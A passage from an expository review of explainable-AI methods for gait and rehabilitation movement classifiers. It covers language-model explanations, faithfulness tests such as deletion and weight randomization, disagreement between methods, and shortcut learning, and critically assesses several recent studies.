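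Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals improve understanding and trust. The evidence for understanding is weak. In the first part of the study, participants could improve simply by staying closer to the prediction on the screen, and the interval group had no advantage when it had to anticipate the model's predictions. They also call interval counterfactuals superior to the other explanations, though they found no significant differences between the three types.

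The effect on reliance is clearer, but it could be good or bad. Participants tended to make larger errors than the model, so choosing the model was usually sensible. The researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so they can't tell whether people shown interval counterfactuals would also follow the model when it was wrong. The participants weren't clinicians, although other researchers have tried counterfactuals with therapists who assess stroke exercises.

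### Where a language model gets its reasons

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given its prompt and what it has written so far. Its explanation of a classifier can therefore only be as good as the information in the prompt.

A language model can reword an explanation that other software has computed. For the patient reaching for the cup, a developer could give the language model the two terms in her log-odds, 1.6 for lean and 0.8 for shoulder elevation, and ask for a plain sentence. The language model may still confuse left and right or add a cause that the software didn't compute, but the therapist can compare the sentence with the numbers.

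The other approach is to give the language model the recording, perhaps with the classifier's label, and ask it to write its own explanation. That explanation may have no connection to how the classifier chose the label. For example, two classifiers might both label the reach as compensation, one because of the lean and the other because of the shoulder. The language model receives the same recording and label in both cases, so it will write the same explanation, apart from random variation. If the explanation attributes the label to the lean, it is wrong about the second classifier and right about the first only by luck.

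Some systems use the language model itself as the classifier and ask it for a label and a reason in one reply. The reason may still not reflect how the model produced the label, because it is also generated text and not a record of the calculation.

### Rewording relevance scores and measurements

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Clinical Decision Support in Gait Analysis*, Giarmatzis, Horst and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to distinguish 292 people with ankle fractures from 211 healthy people, with 91.3% accuracy. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked the parts of each step that influenced the result, as in the maps that Slijepcevic and colleagues drew over force curves. Software turned these parts into phrases such as "vertical force in left leg during loading response". GPT-5 then wrote an explanation and a rehabilitation plan, with and without passages from 24 research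 articles.

Two physiotherapists rated the texts for five patients. GPT-5 averaged above 4 out of 5 on every criterion even without the articles. Adding the articles raised the ratings for clinical benefit by 0.6 points and for completeness by 0.7, but both differences were barely statistically significant. The researchers tested five criteria without correcting for multiple comparisons, and treated repeated ratings of the same five patients as independent.

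High ratings don't show that the text reflected what the network relied on. The prompt included the true diagnosis, so GPT-5 could have written a sensible plan for an ankle fracture without any relevance scores. Giving it another patient's scores would have tested whether the text depended on them. The prompt also presented the size of each relevance score as its clinical significance, from "slight" to "extremely strong". But a network may rely heavily on a part of the step that is barely abnormal, so these words could make a therapist overestimate the problem.

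One plan, for a 23-year-old woman, began with "Weeks 1–4 post-op". The researchers' list of patient details for the prompt includes her age, weight and footwear but not whether or when she had an operation. The physiotherapists preferred such specific plans on average, although this timetable came from the literature rather than her recovery. Trials with clinicians are needed to test whether texts like this improve decisions.

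Ma, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MotionDecipher*, also calculate first and write afterwards, but their reports describe how a patient walks and not why a classifier gave a label. Their software extracts features from joint angles and forces, compares them with those of 46 people without gait problems, and finds a similar passage in an expert's report for the language model to imitate. On 120 patients, most of them under 18, the researchers measured how well each report matched body parts with movements, using the laboratory's own reports as the standard:

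| Method | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted directly with the data | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3, prompted directly with the data | 0.72 |
| Extracted features put into sentences by fixed rules | 0.74 |
| Full MotionDecipher system | 0.91 |

The directly prompted models had no expert's report to imitate, so part of their disadvantage may be stylistic. The fixed rules produce stilted text, such as "Ankle PF/DF at Initial Contact: 0° DF (R), 7° DF (L)", which gives the upward bend of each ankle as the foot lands. But the rules matched Gemini 3 and cannot invent a finding. Ma and colleagues say their system cuts analysis and drafting from 4–6 hours per patient to about two minutes. This excludes the time an expert needs to check the draft.

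### Drafting gait reports after stroke

*OGA-AID* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to score patients' walking as well as describe it. The system fills in the Wisconsin Gait Scale, whose 14 items add up to a score from 13.35 to 42, with higher scores for worse walking. One language-model agent rates eight items, such as step length and toe clearance, from 50 video frames. Another rates the other six from plots of the patient's joint movements alongside those of a similar healthy person. A third writes a draft assessment, which a physiotherapist corrects.

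The researchers tested it on 15 stroke patients, who each walked three times, and compared its scores with those that two physiotherapists had agreed on. The best version, which used Gemini 3 Flash, had an average error of 1.94 points, while the same model had an average error of 2.41 when it did everything in one prompt. Nguyen and colleagues consider an error below 2.25 points acceptable, because that is the smallest change that matters clinically.

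This version's worst score was off by 4.25 points, a serious error that the average hides. With GPT-5.1, dividing the work between agents reduced the average error from 2.35 to 2.05 but increased the worst error from 4.75 to 6.75. The limit of 2.25 is also too loose for tracking progress. If the system scores a patient 1.2 points too high in May and 1.2 too low in June, she will appear to have improved meaningfully when she hasn't changed.

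The choice of language model matters much more for clinics without motion capture. Using only video and the patient's details, GPT-5.1 was off by 2.33 points on average, not much more than its 2.05 with motion capture. Gemini 3 Flash was off by 6.24 points and nearly always underestimated the patient's impairment.

Adding five of a physiotherapist's observations per patient reduced the average error from 1.94 to 1.58, or by 19% (reported in the paper as 22.7%). But all five observations concerned items on the scale, such as hip extension and step length, so they gave the system part of the answer. If the 14 items had equal and independent errors, removing the errors on five items would leave √(9/14), or 80%, of the typical total error. This rough calculation accounts for the whole improvement, so the result is no evidence that the observations helped the system judge the other nine items.

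Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the scores but not the narrative text, and they did not measure whether correcting a draft is faster than writing a report. The item-by-item format, however, lets a physiotherapist compare each rating with the video. ConGaIT, a dashboard for Parkinson's disease, goes further and lets clinicians contest the system's output.

### Language models as exercise coaches and gait classifiers

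In *Rehabilitation Exercise Quality Assessment and Feedback Generation Using Large Language Models*, Tang, Abedi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate feedback for patients who exercise at home. They asked it to judge each repetition and then give advice in the role of a physiotherapist. The prompt contained a few joint angles and similar measurements for every frame, plus some labelled examples. On one public dataset, GPT-4o's best accuracy was 76%, compared with 94% for a network trained for the task. On another, where correct and incorrect attempts are harder to tell apart, GPT-4o reached 70% and the network 63%.

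GPT-4o's output sometimes included invented standards. One reply described a shoulder angle of 160° as "significantly higher than the expected 150°". The prompt contained no such limit, and the physiotherapists behind the dataset may consider anything less than 160° poor. GPT-4o then applied the 150° limit to later recordings in the same conversation. When the researchers prompted it for a certainty score, the score was usually between 0.8 and 1, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

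GPT-4o's advice combined observations from the recording with general tips on things like breathing and strain. Tang and colleagues think the tips enrich the feedback. But the sensors did not record breathing, and a patient at home can't tell which sentences are about her own movement. A developer could solve this by displaying general tips separately. Wrong verdicts are a bigger problem. GPT-4o judged the movement before giving advice, so it could tell a patient who had done the exercise well to correct a mistake she hadn't made. The researchers assessed the feedback only qualitatively, because no public dataset contains therapists' written feedback to compare it with.

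In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Gait Classification Using Text-Encoded Kinematic Waveforms*, Dindorf, Dully and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to name gaits they had already labelled, rate its confidence and justify its answers. Twenty healthy adults walked normally and in six altered ways, for example with stiff knees or in a crouch. GPT-5 received 143 joint-angle values for each step cycle and, in the main test, statistics on normal walking.

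GPT-5 scored 0.70 with the statistics and 0.59 without them, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple method that looks up the most similar labelled recordings scored 0.88, but it had examples of all seven gaits, while GPT-5 had only written descriptions and the statistics. Newer language models may do better.

GPT-5's most frequent mistake was to label a bouncy walk as crouched. In one justification it wrote that "both knees remain excessively flexed across the cycle", although the knees clearly straighten again in the bouncy walk. A therapist who looked at the knee curve would notice the mistake. GPT-5's ratings of its own confidence were only partly helpful. It rated 77% of its answers as high-confidence, and these scored 0.83, so some were wrong even though the test used healthy people imitating simple gaits.

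A language model may give a reason that is true of the patient but had no influence on the label, which is harder to detect than a false reason. Dindorf and colleagues warn that such explanations can be persuasive without being faithful. If GPT-5 cites bent knees when it labels a crouched walk, an engineer can test that reason by straightening the knees in the recording and asking again to see whether the label changes.

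## Checking whether an explanation reflects the model

Straightening the knees in a recording and rerunning the model is a small test of an explanation's faithfulness. Researchers who publish explanations of gait models rarely run such tests. Of the 31 gait studies that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, 16 used methods that work with any model, such as SHAP and LIME, 12 used methods designed for one type of model, and three took a hybrid approach. Only one study measured how faithfully its explanations represented the model. All 31 scored between 83% and 92% on the review's quality checklist, even though it includes an item on validating explanations, so a high score does not show that a study tested its explanations against the model.

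### Why agreement with biomechanics proves little

Researchers often compared their explanations with clinical assessments instead, such as ratings of freezing severity in Parkinson's disease. If the highlighted parts of a step made clinical sense, they took this as support for the explanation.

This reasoning is circular. A therapist wants an explanation to learn whether the model relies on sensible features, so a team that accepts the explanation because it names sensible features has assumed the answer. For the model that scores the man's reach for his cup on time alone, the explanation "trunk lean" would pass the comparison, although it is false. The explanation "12 seconds" is true, but a reviewer who expects a movement problem might conclude that the explanation method had failed. The comparison therefore misses the models that a clinic most needs to catch. The problem gets worse if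 the team tries several methods and keeps the one with the most sensible map.

Clinical knowledge becomes useful after a separate test has shown that the explanation is faithful. A strange explanation is then evidence against the model.

### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

The most common test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Suppose a network gives the man's reach a 0.90 probability of compensation. An engineer cuts the recording into five equal segments and replaces them one at a time with the values for an upright, motionless trunk. Assume that replacing segments one to five lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.03 respectively, regardless of the order in which they are replaced. The saliency map ranks the third segment first, then the fourth, second, fifth and first.

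| Segments replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random order, on average | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, use the degradation score, which averages the gap between the last row and the first:

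score = (1 / m) × Σ (output with lowest-ranked first − output with highest-ranked first)

Here m is the number of steps. For the man's reach, the score is (0.43 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.43 + 0) / 5 = 0.41. Scores can range from −1 to 1. A score of zero means the ranking carries no information, and a map with the order reversed would score −0.41.

The random row matters because the probability falls whichever segments the engineer deletes. A drop from 0.90 to 0.58 after removing the two segments ranked most important is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with the drop after removing two at random. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which introduces a new classifier for time series, gives a real example with recordings of handwriting movements. On one faithfulness score, where higher is better, plain gradients reached 0.82 and random importance values reached 0.77.

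A team can also use deletion to choose between methods. *Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion* compared several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and other methods by how steeply a network's accuracy fell as the researchers removed the highest-ranked features. Accuracy fell more steeply with LRP-Z and LRP-Epsilon than with a third version, which the researchers nevertheless credit with balancing crucial and less critical features. A team should decide how it will judge the methods before it sees the results.

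### Recordings that no patient could produce

As with SHAP, "deleting" a segment means replacing it. If the man is leaning 12 centimetres forward when the replaced segment begins, his trunk snaps upright in a single frame, which in a video with 30 frames a second is a speed of 3.6 metres a second. It snaps forward again when the segment ends. The training data contained no such movement, so if the output changes, the cause may be the lost information or the sudden movement.

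Comparing with random deletion removes part of this problem, because deleting random segments also creates jumps. But replacing three neighbouring frames creates two jumps, while replacing three scattered frames creates six. Saliency maps tend to highlight continuous stretches, so the random comparison should use stretches of the same length.

The replacement value can also resemble movement that the network associates with one of the classes. If the network has learned that a motionless trunk means a normal reach, filling a segment with a motionless trunk pushes its output towards "normal" for every recording. Almost any map of a compensated reach will then look faithful, because the output shifts whichever segment is replaced. Even a correct map of a normal reach will look unfaithful, because the replacement doesn't move the output away from "normal".

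Baer and colleagues looked for this effect with two types of network on four datasets, none of them medical. They found that deletion tests often worked well for one class and poorly for another, and that the replacements with the strongest effect overall often had the largest differences between classes. They propose subtracting a penalty:

adjusted score = average score − α × ½ × |score for class 1 − score for class 0|

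If a method scores 1 for patients who compensate and 0 for those who don't, its average is 0.5, but its adjusted score with α set to 1 is 0. Reporting the two groups' scores separately would be even more useful to a clinic, since the clinic might need explanations for only one group.

Researchers can also test these checks with artificial recordings. They put a known pattern into each recording and see whether the map finds it. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses such data to compare deletion scores with the known answer. In AnchorMoE's artificial tests, basic gradient methods sometimes did no better than random values, and occasionally did worse, when the decisive pattern was rare or had several parts. These benchmarks are also imperfect, because researchers know where they put the pattern but not whether the network learned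 to use it.

### Two accepted tests, two winners

Even without these technical problems, deletion can answer different questions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of the measures are

comprehensiveness = original output − output without the named inputs

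sufficiency = original output − output with only the named inputs

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a low sufficiency value.

Suppose a model uses trunk lean, shoulder elevation and elbow extension, and gives the man a score of 0.80. Trunk lean and shoulder elevation carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them. One explanation of the score lists trunk lean, and another lists elbow extension.

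| Explanation | Output without the named input | Comprehensiveness | Output with only the named input | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk lean | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Elbow extension | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Elbow extension ranks first on comprehensiveness because nothing else can replace it, while trunk lean ranks first on sufficiency because it supports most of the score by itself. Neither result is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between the two tests must depend on the claim being made and how people will use the explanation. If the screen shows the therapist "the score depends on this movement", the engineer should test that claim by removing the movement. If it shows "this movement alone was enough for a high score", the engineer should keep the movement and remove the rest.

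The example also shows that a deletion test can miss something the model uses. Removing trunk lean alone changed nothing, but removing it along with shoulder elevation would lower the output to 0.30, so joints that move together need to be tested as a group.

### Replacing the model's weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, redrawing the map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same once all the weights are random cannot be explaining what the network learned.

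Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

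In maps made with integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. The rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when only the size of the values counted, but fell to zero almost at once when their signs counted too. The method multiplies each slope by the input's distance from the baseline, so the shape of the input shows in the map whatever the slopes are. With movement data, even an untrained network could therefore produce a map of a reach with a bright hand. Unsigned drawings, like the joint sizes that Rafat and colleagues propose for home exercise, discard the part of the map that is most sensitive to the model.

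In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its maps should then differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The same test in rehabilitation would assign "compensation" and "normal" to the recordings at random. A map that still picks out the trunk and shoulder would reflect how people reach, not what the model learned about compensation.

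Passing a weight-randomization test is weak evidence that an explanation reflects the model. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because the noise would change with the weights. A failure needs careful interpretation too, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the test used images built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. If only one arm moves in a recording, maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight that arm because there is nothing else to highlight. An exercise in which several body parts move but only one affects the score gives a fairer test.

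### Repeating the explanation after a small change

A stability test changes the input slightly and compares the two explanations:

instability = relative change in the explanation / relative change in the input

If moving a sensor alters the recorded values by 1% and the importance values by 40%, the ratio is 40. Lower is better.

High instability in explanations may occur because the explanation method is erratic or because the model has switched to other features. To help separate these causes, researchers often count only input changes that leave the predicted class the same. Even then, the model may have used different features to reach the same prediction.

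Explanations can also be checked by repeating them with new recordings and retrained models. *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning* compared relevance maps across several walking trials, data splits and network designs, and found them similar in the vast majority of cases. The maps are therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but they could still reflect a flaw in LRP itself, which would appear in all of them.

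### Infant movement and cerebral palsy

The most thorough tests on movement data come from a Norwegian group that studies early signs of cerebral palsy. The group's first study, *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2024), examined a system of 70 neural networks that analyzes infant skeletons extracted from video. The networks were built from videos of 557 infants at 13 hospitals, filmed between 9 and 18 weeks of age. The researchers compared Grad-CAM with the older class activation mapping (CAM), which weights the network's internal maps by its output weights instead of by gradients. Both methods give each of 19 body points an importance value. The researchers used random values as a baseline.

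To avoid impossible movements, the researchers shifted a body point by 1% of the infant's height in the same direction in every frame. They did this 50 times for each five-second window, first with the highest-ranked point, then with the top two, and so on. They repeated the process with the lower-ranked points and added up the changes in the model's output.

| Points moved | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random values |
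|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked, all networks combined (higher is better) | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| Low-ranked, all networks combined (lower is better) | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High-ranked, network design 10 alone | 0.680 | 0.621 | 0.762 |
| Low-ranked, network design 10 alone | 0.525 | 0.628 | 0.588 |

For the full system, both methods did better than random values, more clearly at finding unimportant points than important ones. For one of the ten network designs, random values did better than both methods at finding important points, and better than Grad-CAM at finding unimportant ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results give no reason to show clinicians that network's maps.

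The statistics make the advantage look more certain than it is. The published test values imply about 3,000 independent measurements per method, which is what 19 rankings for each of 160 windows would give. But the 19 results from each window overlap heavily, so the number of independent measurements is much closer to 160. All 160 windows also came from infants whom the system had classified correctly, so the methods were not tested on its mistakes.

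CAM and Grad-CAM were more stable than random values for joint positions, with ratios of about 39 against 146. This shows little, because freshly drawn random numbers change every time. The researchers also recommend Grad-CAM for finding signs related to velocity, since its stability ratio for velocity was 2.9 million and CAM's was 3.6 million. These ratios are a poor basis for choosing a method. They are probably so large because shifting a joint equally in every frame hardly changes its velocity, so the formula divides by a number close to zero.

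In the second study, *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the highlighted body points. They took 493 windows that the system rated as very high risk and 493 that it rated as very low risk. They slowed down or sped up the highlighted body parts, then did the same with the rest of the body. The software moved whole limbs together to preserve bone length, and kept the original positions while changing the timing between them.

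| Edit | Original risk | Highlighted parts edited | Other parts edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk windows sped up, CAM | 0.89 | Little change | 0.36 to 0.15 |
| High-risk windows sped up, Grad-CAM | 0.89 | Little change | Below 0.20 |
| Low-risk windows slowed down, CAM | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Low-risk windows slowed down, Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

In the high-risk windows, both methods highlighted the head, and Grad-CAM also highlighted the neck and shoulders. Editing the movement of these body parts barely changed the predicted risk. Speeding up the arms, legs and hips, which neither method had highlighted, was enough to change the prediction from high risk to low, so a clinician who relied on either map would have watched the wrong parts of the infant's body.

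There are ways to defend the maps. The unhighlighted group contained most of the body, so editing it changed far more of the input, and the researchers did not test random groups of equal size. The fastest edits went up to five times beyond the fast end of the normal range, where the network's output is less reliable. Pellano and colleagues suggest that head movement may matter in a way their edits did not capture. But changing the angles of the highlighted parts had no effect either, and anyone who wants to show the map has to demonstrate that it reflects the model.

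The first study's more favourable result is consistent with this one, because only 24 of its 160 windows came from infants with cerebral palsy, so its averages mostly describe infants without it. This imbalance and the class differences reported by Baer and colleagues are both reasons to test explanations separately for the patients whose treatment might depend on them.

The method's results on one model are also weak evidence of how well it will explain another. *Opening the Black Box*, a thesis that brings this work together, reports that CAM and Grad-CAM did worse than random values on a network that recognised everyday activities from skeleton data.

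### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods contradict each other. They considered it a disagreement when the methods differed in the top features, the order of those features or the direction of their effects. Different numbers alone did not count, since SHAP values and LIME coefficients have different meanings.

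The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If one method's top three features are trunk lean, time and elbow extension, and another's are time, trunk lean and shoulder elevation, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement is zero because no feature holds the same place in both lists.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. On a table with only seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. On text, where every word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they rated large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rated single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.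 A raw movement recording is more like the single pixels than the patches, so it is sensible to sum importance over joints and phases before comparing methods.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how steeply the model's output changes with each input, while the second measures how much each input contributes to the output relative to a baseline, so both can be right about the same reaching movement. Two methods meant to measure the same thing should agree, and a conflict between them needs an explanation.

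In an online study of how people handle disagreements between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons given concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is the circular check again. The paper reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or offered no solution, which represents 12 of the 14 people who said they met disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no answer, and the other two proposed measuring faithfulness.

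Lan, Lempereur and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative comparison of explainable AI methods for interpreting deep learning–based classification*, did measure before choosing. They worked with networks that diagnose childhood gait disorders from three-dimensional motion capture, with accuracies between 77% and 99%. On three datasets, and with several network designs, they compared four methods:

- LIME
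- integrated gradients
- DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input
- sequential feature selection, which adds or removes features step by step and follows the accuracy

Lan and colleagues' quantitative analysis favoured integrated gradients. That is a good reason for a gait laboratory to try this method first, but the laboratory still needs to run its own test because results changed so much between networks in the cerebral palsy work. Lan and colleagues also found that using only some of the critical features could be more accurate than using all of them. This finding can help a developer build a better model, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations reflect the first network, because features can be useful for diagnosis even if that network ignored them.

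Agreement between explanation methods is also limited as evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can control the amount of disagreement by rewarding a model during training when explanation methods give similar answers. A manufacturer's SHAP and LIME charts could therefore match because the model was trained to make them match, so a buyer should also ask for the deletion results.

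### A minimum set of checks

Any developer who has the model and some recordings from patients it was not trained on can run the following checks. There is no agreed standard for where to stop, so the right-hand column is a matter of judgement. A team should write down its own limits before running the checks.

| Check | Do not show the explanation if |
|---|---|
| Replace the highest-ranked segments or joints, and compare with random ones of the same size. Use two kinds of replacement and report each patient group separately. | It does no better than random in a group that will receive it |
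| Make a realistic edit to the highlighted movement, such as a change of speed, and the same edit to an equally large part of the body that is not highlighted. | The other part changes the score more |
| Replace the model's weights with random ones and draw the map again. | The map hardly changes |
| Record the same patient twice on one day, with the sensors or camera repositioned. | The main reason changes although the movement and the score have not |
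| Run a second method that answers the same question. | The two name opposite directions for a leading feature and the deletion test cannot decide between them |

Failing the first or second check is the most serious, because the explanation then highlights something that affects the model's output less than what it leaves out. Failing the fourth may be fixable. If the explanation alternates between trunk lean and shoulder elevation, the developer can combine them into one item and run the checks again.

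Most of the computing falls to the developer. Pellano and colleagues needed 163 hours on a graphics card to test CAM on the full system and 238 hours to test Grad-CAM, though testing both methods and the random comparison on a single network took about a day. This is too long to run for each patient, but a manufacturer can test each version of the model and give buyers the results. A hospital without access to the model's weights can still run the edits and the repeat recordings.

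An explanation method that does well on average can still be wrong about one patient's score. The software can check each explanation in the background by replacing the highlighted part of the recording, then print the result beside the map: "Replacing the highlighted part lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.45; replacing other parts of the same length lowers it to 0.81 on average." If the two drops are similar, the software should leave out the map and show the therapist the score with the recording.

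## Using explanations to find errors and bias in a model

An explanation that passes these checks shows what a model relies on, including things it should not. Developers can use such explanations to look for faults by comparing hundreds of them, editing recordings and retraining the model. Clinicians have a harder task because they have one score for one patient and a few minutes to decide whether it is wrong. So far, explanations have mainly helped developers who already suspected a particular fault.

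### Shortcuts in movement data

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the condition. Suppose a team films stroke patients reaching for a cup in a hospital and healthy volunteers doing the same in a university laboratory. A network can tell the two groups apart by the chairs they sit in rather than how they move. It will look accurate on these videos but misclassify healthy people filmed in the hospital.

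| Shortcut | How it could arise | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Patients and healthy people come from different places | Record healthy people in the patients' clinic |
| Sensor placement | The therapist who sees the most severe patients straps the sensor higher | Record the same person with the sensor in both positions |
| Walking speed | Patients walk more slowly | Ask healthy people to walk slowly |
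| Footwear | Patients keep their orthopaedic shoes on | Record the same people in both kinds of shoe |

*Moonwalk* (2024) describes a wearable system that recognises people by their walk. It worked reasonably well on a new walking surface, but new shoes split each person's data into two clusters and made recognition worse. Adding 12 people from the more varied dataset to the 42 in the original training and tuning data improved the results considerably. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025) lists device placement, mood and fatigue among the reasons a person's walking data can vary over time.

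Walking speed is a less clear case because many diseases slow people down. A model that detects Parkinson's disease by speed relies on a real effect of the disease, but it will also flag a healthy person with a sore foot. Whether speed counts as a shortcut depends on what the clinic wants to measure.

Sometimes a developer can rule out a shortcut by counting participants. *Data-Driven Based Approach to Aid Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* explains that the public foot-force recordings used by Mittal and colleagues and Choi and colleagues come from three studies with different protocols. In one, people walked while doing a second task, and in another they walked with and without a rhythmic sound. A network might learn to recognise which study a recording came from, but patients made up 62%, 54% and 55% of the participants in the three studies, so using the study alone would work no better than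 always predicting "patient". Recognising the study could still help the network to grade severity if the studies recruited patients at different stages of the disease.

Most of these shortcuts would be hard to see in a saliency map. As with the force-plate maps, highlighted humps could reflect either a slow pace or a weak push-off. A misplaced sensor changes every sample in the recording, so there is no single place for the map to highlight.

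### When a network recognises the patient

Another shortcut is to recognise the person, which models can do very accurately. In *Explaining the Unique Nature of Individual Gait Patterns with Deep Learning*, 57 healthy people each walked barefoot 20 times in a single session. The researchers divided each person's walks at random, using about 16 for training, two for tuning and two for testing. Using only the forces under the feet, convolutional networks identified the right person 99% of the time and a linear support vector machine 100%, while guessing would be right less than 2% of the time. *Individuality decoded by running patterns* mentions a similar result for 104 people, based on the pressure under their feet.

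This way of splitting the data is correct for recognising people, since a network can only name someone it has trained on. It is a mistake when the aim is to diagnose new patients, because the network can recognise the walker and repeat the diagnosis it learned for that person. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, call this a record-wise split and illustrate the problem with four imaginary people:

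| Walking speed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1.0 metres per second | Healthy |
| 0.6 metres per second | Parkinson's disease |
| 0.4 metres per second | Healthy |
| 0.2 metres per second | Parkinson's disease |

Suppose four people contribute ten recordings each, and the developer splits the 40 recordings at random into training and test sets. The model will get every test recording right because it can learn, for example, that the only person who walks at 0.4 metres per second is healthy. If it has to diagnose people it has not trained on, it will misjudge the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy will fall to about 50%.

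A feature attribution would not reveal the problem, because it would attribute the diagnosis entirely to walking speed, and a neurologist would probably find that reasonable. A graph of the model's output against speed would be more informative. It would show the diagnosis switching from Parkinson's disease to healthy, back to Parkinson's disease and back to healthy as speed increased, which is not how any disease behaves. With hundreds of features, however, the developer is unlikely to find a graph that shows the problem so clearly.

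Saeb and colleagues also measured the effect on real recordings from 30 people who carried a smartphone during everyday activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. With a record-wise split, the model's error was 2%, even with data from only two people. When the model was tested on new people, the error was 27% with the least training data and about 7% with the most. In simulations, the record-wise split was most misleading when there were few people, as is usual in rehabilitation research.

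Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions and found that 28 had used record-wise splits. The median error in those studies was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in the studies that kept each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. The studies dealt with different problems, so the splits may not account for the whole gap.

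*Wearable Sensor-Based Residual Multifeature Fusion Shrinkage Networks for Human Activity Recognition* describes a related problem with overlapping windows. If software cuts a recording into two-second windows that start one second apart, neighbouring windows share half their samples. A random split can then put one window in the training data and its neighbour in the test data. Developers can prevent both problems by testing the model on people whose recordings they did not use in training. *Subject-Level Classification of Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head*, a study of hip disease, does this and also combines the predictions for all of a person's steps into one. If a model is meant to follow a single patient, the developer should instead train it on that patient's earlier sessions and test it on later ones.

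Relevance maps are unlikely to reveal that a network is recognising individual patients rather than their condition. For one of the 57 walkers, the map highlighted the ankle as it extended before push-off, and the right knee and hip as the foot landed. A therapist would find the same map convincing in a diagnostic model. The researchers suggest that this kind of personal signature could guide treatment, such as strengthening the muscles that extend the ankle. But all the walkers were healthy, so a movement that distinguishes one of them from the rest is not a symptom.

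The maps could at most give a developer a hint. If they differ greatly between patients with the same diagnosis but hardly change between recordings of the same patient, the network may be recognising individuals. The maps could also differ because patients with the same diagnosis walk differently, so the developer needs to retrain the network with no patient's recordings in both the training and test data, and see how far its accuracy falls.

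### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Developers can test a model for shortcuts they have thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations also reveal unexpected ones. They cite a network for detecting hip fractures that turned out to rely on the type of X-ray scanner.

For their experiments, the researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag, added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They then checked whether the network had learned the shortcut by adding it to other images:

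shortcut score = images that switch to the planted class / images tested

They counted only images that the network had not already put in that class. A network that scored above 0.85 relied on the shortcut, and one that scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts served as a sound network for comparison.

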